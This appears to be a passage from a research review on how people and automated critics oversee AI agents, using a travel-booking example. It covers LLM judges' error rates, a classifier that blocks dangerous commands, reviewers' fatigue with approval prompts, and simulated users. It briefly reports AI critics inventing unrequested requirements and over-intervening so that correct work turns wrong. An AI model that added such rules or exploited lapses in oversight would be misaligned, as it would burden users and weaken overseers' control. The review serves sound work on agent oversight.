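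The agent can calculate how much to doubt the passenger. Suppose invitations give the right date 95% of the time, the passenger remembers dates correctly 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. If Thursday and Friday are the only candidates and initially equally likely, the odds in favour of Thursday, the invitation's date, are (0.95/0.05) × (0.15/0.85), or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. The agent shouldn't simply obey her, but a 23% chance that she is right is too high to ignore.

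If she answers "Friday" again from memory, she adds no evidence. An agent that counted her answer as a second independent report would lower its estimate for Thursday to 37% and switch to Friday just because she repeated herself. The policy shaping formula has the same flaw, since it counts two labels from the same mistaken person as separate evidence. But if she opens her email and finds that the organisers have moved the workshop, her answer is much stronger evidence. If such answers are right 99% of the time, the chance that the workshop is on Thursday falls to about 16%.

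Sometimes the agent has to act before she replies. Suppose it follows the invitation, with a 23% chance of error, and the wrong ticket would waste £150. The expected loss is about £34, so paying £20 extra for a full refund is worth it. This is the only technique in the table that doesn't depend on reading the person correctly. The refund still protects against the loss if the agent's estimate of her memory is wrong, or if she knows the date and later changes her mind.

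*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews similar ways to use advice that may be wrong, though the adviser is a language model. A system can give the advice less weight, check it before acting, limit the choices it can affect, or carry out only the first steps of a plan before deciding whether to continue. All of these could apply to a human critic, but checking works only for facts. Samani and Atkeson also recommend recording each piece of advice before anything else changes it. If an agent quietly fixed mistakes in the passenger's corrections and then judged those corrections by how her trips turned out, it would give her credit for its own fixes.

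### What the tests of clarification show

Asking for clarification can help a great deal when the person has information the agent lacks. The large gains in the HAS-Bench and Magentic-UI tests are consistent with this, though the interaction in those tests could include more than answering questions.

The desktop experiments by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of clarification. GPT-5 gained 13 points in consistency when the request spelled out the criteria for success, roughly what it could have gained by asking about every unclear point and getting perfect answers. Explaining a misunderstanding after a failure added 7 points over a plain retry.

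In all of these tests, however, the person or simulated user was there to supply useful information, so the tests don't show what happens when the person answering is mistaken. Confirmation is meant to handle that case.

There is less evidence on whether a question makes people notice their own errors. One person in the aquarium study noticed the agent's wrong assumption about residency because the agent asked about it, and the summary design that listed assumptions had the highest catch rate. But questions can also steer people. Most users of the spreadsheet agent answered its questions and changed nothing else, so they probably didn't examine issues it didn't ask about.

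Showing people evidence can also either correct their mistakes or make them abandon correct answers. Some of Rosset's annotators may have changed their verdicts out of deference to the verifier, and a passenger who correctly remembers that the workshop has moved might likewise doubt herself when the agent shows her an old invitation. To measure this, researchers could give some users a wrong date and others the right one, have the agent challenge both groups, and count how many users in each group withdraw their corrections.

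## Can an automated critic take the person's place?

An automated critic is a model, classifier or program that judges an agent's plan or actions in place of a person. Anthropic's classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the permission experiment, is one example. Whether such a critic could replace the passenger in the Lisbon example depends on what the agent needs from her.

| What the agent needs | In the Lisbon example | What makes the answer right |
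|---|---|---|
| A check against a fixed rule | Does the hotel booking cover every night? | The rule and the bookings |
| A prediction of failure | Will this search end without a usable flight? | How the run turns out |
| A judgement of quality | Is this a good itinerary? | Common standards, and partly her taste |
| Her preference | Would she rather sleep longer or save £45? | What she wants |
| Permission to act | May the agent buy the ticket? | Her consent |

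### Checking fixed rules

Once a person has written a rule down, a program can apply it to every plan without fatigue. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning group trips, applies nine such checks to each plan, including whether each night has exactly one hotel booking and whether each attraction is open when the travellers arrive.

A preference can also become a rule once the user states it. *VeriTrip* (2026) uses programs to measure how many of a traveller's stated preferences for food and accommodation a plan satisfies. Similarly, if a traveller has said that she won't fly before nine, a program can check the departure times for her.

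Language models used to be poor critics of plans. In *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?*, Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 180 travel plans. For up to four rounds, a critic commented on each plan and GPT-4-Turbo revised it. The critic was a program with hard-coded rules, one of two language models, or a generator of random comments in the right format. Before any feedback, 7.2% of the plans met every requirement.

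| Critic | Improved in round 1 | Made worse in round 1 | Fully valid after round 1 | Fully valid after round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded rules | 46.1% | 1.1% | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 34.4% | 25.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22.2% | 25.0% | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Random comments | 21.7% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% |

The model critics missed real violations and invented others, which led to needless changes to sound plans. GPT-4-Turbo's comments improved more plans than random ones did in the first round, but they spoiled just as many. After four rounds, they left 12 valid plans, one fewer than random comments did. The comparison favors the hard-coded rules, though, because the benchmark used the same rules to score the plans.

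These models are long out of date. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a survey, describes later travel planners that did much better with added critics or with tools that can prove whether a plan meets its constraints. It cautions that one of the studies behind these results used simplified requests without realistic preferences.

Models can still invent requirements when they write the rules themselves. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a concert in Nashville and then songs by the performers. A model-written checklist also required ticket information and web links, which nobody had asked for. The run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the invented items, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

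### Judging whether a run succeeded

Many tasks have no written rules for checking success, so researchers often have a language model read the record of a run and judge whether it succeeded. A false positive is a run the model accepts but people labelled a failure, and a false negative is a run it rejects but people labelled a success.

Wang, Gu and colleagues compared 30 such judges, each combining one of six methods with one of five models, on their 931 phone runs. Rosset and colleagues compared two existing web judges with their own Universal Verifier, which writes a list of criteria for each task and looks for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. The table shows three of the phone judges, chosen to show the range, and all three web judges. The phone judges' error rates are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

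| Runs | Judge | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 931 phone runs | Simple judge with Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 4% | 91% |
| | SPA-Bench judge with Qwen2.5-VL | 40% | 2% | 80% |
| | A3 final-screen judge with GPT-5-mini | 7% | 38% | 76% |
| 106 web runs | WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 48% |
| | WebJudge with o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 64% |
| | Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 88% |

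The best automated judge of phone runs comes close to a careful person. Two of the students who labelled those runs agreed 88.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each student was right about 94% of the time, compared with 91% for the judge. In *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 Mini similarly agreed with people on 89% of 128 phone runs (kappa 0.77).

Accuracy alone doesn't show which judge to use. If used as critics during a task, the SPA-Bench judge would accept 40% of failed work, and the Universal Verifier would reject nearly a third of good work. Rejecting good work is less serious if the agent can check again, but it can also make the agent abandon a correct answer.

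The choice of model affects which mistakes a judge makes. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five methods had misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were successes that the judges rejected, often because they relied on the last screen and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 were failures that the judges accepted, often because they overlooked a condition in the request, such as "nearest" in a search for a parking lot. Only 22 runs were on both lists, so a second judge built on a different model might catch some of the first one's errors.

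Judging single steps is harder. *OSWorld-Pro* compared GPT-5.6 models with its human annotators, using a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" answers. These are the results for the largest model at its highest reasoning setting:

| Question about a step | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal did it aim at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
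| Did it make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Was the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

People labelled 15.3% of cases impossible, but the model labelled only 5.1%. It did somewhat better on this question with reasoning switched off. A critic that rarely recognises a dead end will let an agent keep trying, which is a serious weakness during a task. The model also received each recording whole, so it could see how the run ended, which a critic watching a live run could not.

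The savings are very large, however. This model judged all 305 tasks for about $250 (82 cents each), whereas the human labels took more than 5,000 hours (about 16 hours per task). The saving would be smaller in ordinary use, because a user reviewing one run wouldn't label every step so carefully.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these error rates are measured against human labels, which can also be wrong. The expert on Rosset's team, for example, rejected 8 of the 30 runs that an earlier benchmark's annotators had passed. If the expert was right and the same share of passed runs were mislabeled across a test set, a perfect judge would appear to have a false-negative rate of 27%, and a judge that made the same mistakes as the annotators would score better.

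The Universal Verifier's results depend heavily on when people gave their labels. Before annotators saw its verdicts, its kappa with them was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. After they read its verdicts and reasoning, its kappa with them rose to 0.63, and its apparent false-negative rate fell from 62% to 35%. The annotators may have been correcting their own mistakes or deferring to the verifier, so the earlier figures may understate how good it is and the later ones may overstate it. The earlier figures don't support the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, for which the paper cites a kappa of 0.58.

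The number of runs on which annotators disagreed about how well the agent had worked only fell from 29 to 28 after they read the verifier's reasoning. They may have been applying different standards, and pointing out a missed screenshot can't resolve that.

A program's labels can also differ from people's. On the part of the phone data that came with rule-based checkers, the checkers matched the human labels 94.6% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the checker or the human labeler could be wrong.

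There is even less evidence on whether automatic scores reflect the quality of a travel plan. *TREK* (2026) had ten researchers and five people from the travel industry rate its 533 reference plans, which averaged 4.25 out of 5 for realism and practicality. These ratings support the quality of the reference plans, but *TREK* leaves for future work whether its automatic scores match people's ratings of plans written by agents.

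### Knowing when to step in

A live critic also has to decide when to speak, and even one that predicts failure accurately can make an agent's results worse. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision in a teaching task. A small language model played a student and wrote out its reasoning on a maths problem, faulty code or a brain teaser. A second model, the teacher, read the reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait or send a single message, and the student then continued from that point.

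Across 1,500 problems, the four teacher models stepped in 90% of the time, on average after only 18% of the student's reasoning. Telling them to intervene only when necessary made little difference. In addition, 25 people taught the same student on 30 of the brain teasers, and another 25 read a whole attempt before deciding whether to step in.

| On the 30 brain teasers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
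| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Share of the reasoning read first | 74% | 24% |
| Stepped in when the student would have been right | 37% | 72% |
| The same, but deciding after the whole attempt | 40% | 0% |

The last two rows are rough estimates because they cover only six brain teasers. The models left correct work alone when they had the whole attempt and knew whether the answer was right. People still intervened at about the same rate, sometimes to praise the student or to point out a flawed step on the way to a right answer.

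Teo and colleagues criticise the models for giving away solutions, because students learn by working things out. That criticism doesn't apply to an agent booking a flight, which can simply use the answer. The timing of the models' messages is more relevant, since they often stepped in before there was a mistake to correct. The messages turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of interventions and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. The student was right 43% of the time without help, so the messages changed roughly one in eight of the right answers they interrupted to wrong ones.

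When the critic had the whole attempt and the verdict, the share of harmful interventions fell to 1.2%. A critic of a running agent never has that information, so its results are likely to be closer to the first set.

### Standing in for the user

If an automated critic could predict what the user wants, the agent would not need to ask. *iOSWorld* tests part of this idea with a fictional phone owner, Jordan Avery, whose habits show up in the data of 26 apps. In one task, the agent has to identify Jordan's most common route and book a ride along it. The best agent passed 54% of the tasks that depended on such patterns. These tasks have a right answer because their makers put the pattern in the data, but a record of past rides can't show that Jordan would rather walk today.

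Many agent tests go further and use a language model to play the whole user. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that researchers had seldom compared these simulated users directly with real ones. Two larger comparisons followed in 2026, both using τ-bench tasks.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The simulated users varied less in their behavior and were more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. They also often rated the conversation higher than people did.

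Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the user shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones, so a fixed adjustment to the score would not correct the error. The simulated users were the poorest match for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

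Simulated users are useful for comparing agents quickly under identical conditions, according to the larger study. But they are a weak guide to in-loop feedback because they produce too few objections. The human participants were also given their goals by the test, so these comparisons don't show how well a model can predict a real person's own wishes.

### One score for many users

A critic that matches people on average may still suit a particular user badly. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that the same system can be reliable for one person and unreliable for another, because they use it for different things:

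failure rate for a user = sum over task types of (share of the user's tasks × failure rate on that type)

Suppose an agent fails on 2% of simple return flights and 30% of trips through several cities. Its failure rate would be 16% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. It would be 3.4% for someone who books return flights 95% of the time, and 24.4% for a tour organiser who books them 20% of the time.

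Users can also disagree about what counts as a failure, as with the table booked through OpenTable instead of Resy. A critic that sees only the request and the booking can't be right both for a user who minds the change and for one who doesn't.

Zhao's article is a perspective and reports no new experiments, but its argument applies to critics as well as agents. A judge's 91% accuracy is an average over 68 phone apps, measured against nine students' idea of success. The same judge may be much less accurate for a user who mostly gives the agent tasks with several conditions.

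### Permission to act

A critic can check whether the user has given permission, but it can't give permission for her. Under Rosset's guidelines, an agent that stops before a purchase has done its job if it lacked permission to buy, and has failed if it had permission.

We can learn almost nothing about this from the accuracy figures for web judges, because such cases are so rare in the test sets. Rosset and colleagues ran their verifier on nearly 3,000 runs, and it found about two errors of this kind.

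Users can delegate some of this authority. If the passenger tells the agent that it may buy any refundable ticket under £150, a program can check each purchase against that limit. She still gives the permission and is responsible for choosing a sensible limit. If a classifier predicts that she would approve a £400 ticket, buying it on the basis of that prediction would still be unauthorised.

### Dividing the work

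The argument for automated critics is that they cost little, answer quickly and do not tire, while people miss most dangerous commands and many wrong results. The counterargument is that only people have the preferences and the authority. Each argument is strong for a different part of the job, since it makes little sense to have people reread every routine command or to let a model decide what people want.

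A natural division is to automate the checks on routine actions and leave goals, plans and irreversible choices to people. Researchers have tested parts of it:

| Division of work | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A classifier checks routine commands, and people review high-stakes changes | Anthropic tested the classifier on planted commands, but not the human review that it recommends alongside |
| An algorithm watches the agent and hands problems to a person | In Alibaba's field experiment, handovers for technical problems went well and late ones for frustrated customers went badly |
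| Experts review the cases in which the agent has low confidence | In the study of patient records, this reduced the reviews needed, but the reviewers were hypothetical |
| People edit the plan, and the agent carries it out alone | In He and colleagues' experiment, editing lowered the average success rate |
| People set the standards, and a model refines and applies them | Rosset and colleagues tried this when building their verifier |

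The plan-editing result is the hardest to reconcile with the proposed division. But those participants had no preferences to add, so reviewing a plan may be more useful when the reviewer is the person who will take the trip. It may also help to have that person review only what they know, such as the dates and the budget, and have a program check that the steps are complete. *GNNVerifier* (2026) describes a system along these lines, Veri-Plan, which checks a model's plan by formal methods and gives the user several controls.

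The verifier experiment suggests why people should set the standards. A coding agent that designed a verifier from general principles reached about 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time. It mostly made small adjustments, whereas the expert worked out broad rules, such as separating trivial faults from serious ones. When the agent started from the expert's best version, it improved that version. The verifier's false-positive rate was 1% on the 140 runs the researchers used to develop it and 8% on the outside annotators' runs, and the second figure is a better guide to new work.

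Automating routine checks would also change how people handle the decisions left to them. With fewer prompts, they might read each one more carefully, as testers seemed to do early in a session. But they might also assume the classifier has already removed anything dangerous and approve the remaining prompts without reading them. Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough by itself, since people in the phone app study became less careful even with only a few warnings a day.
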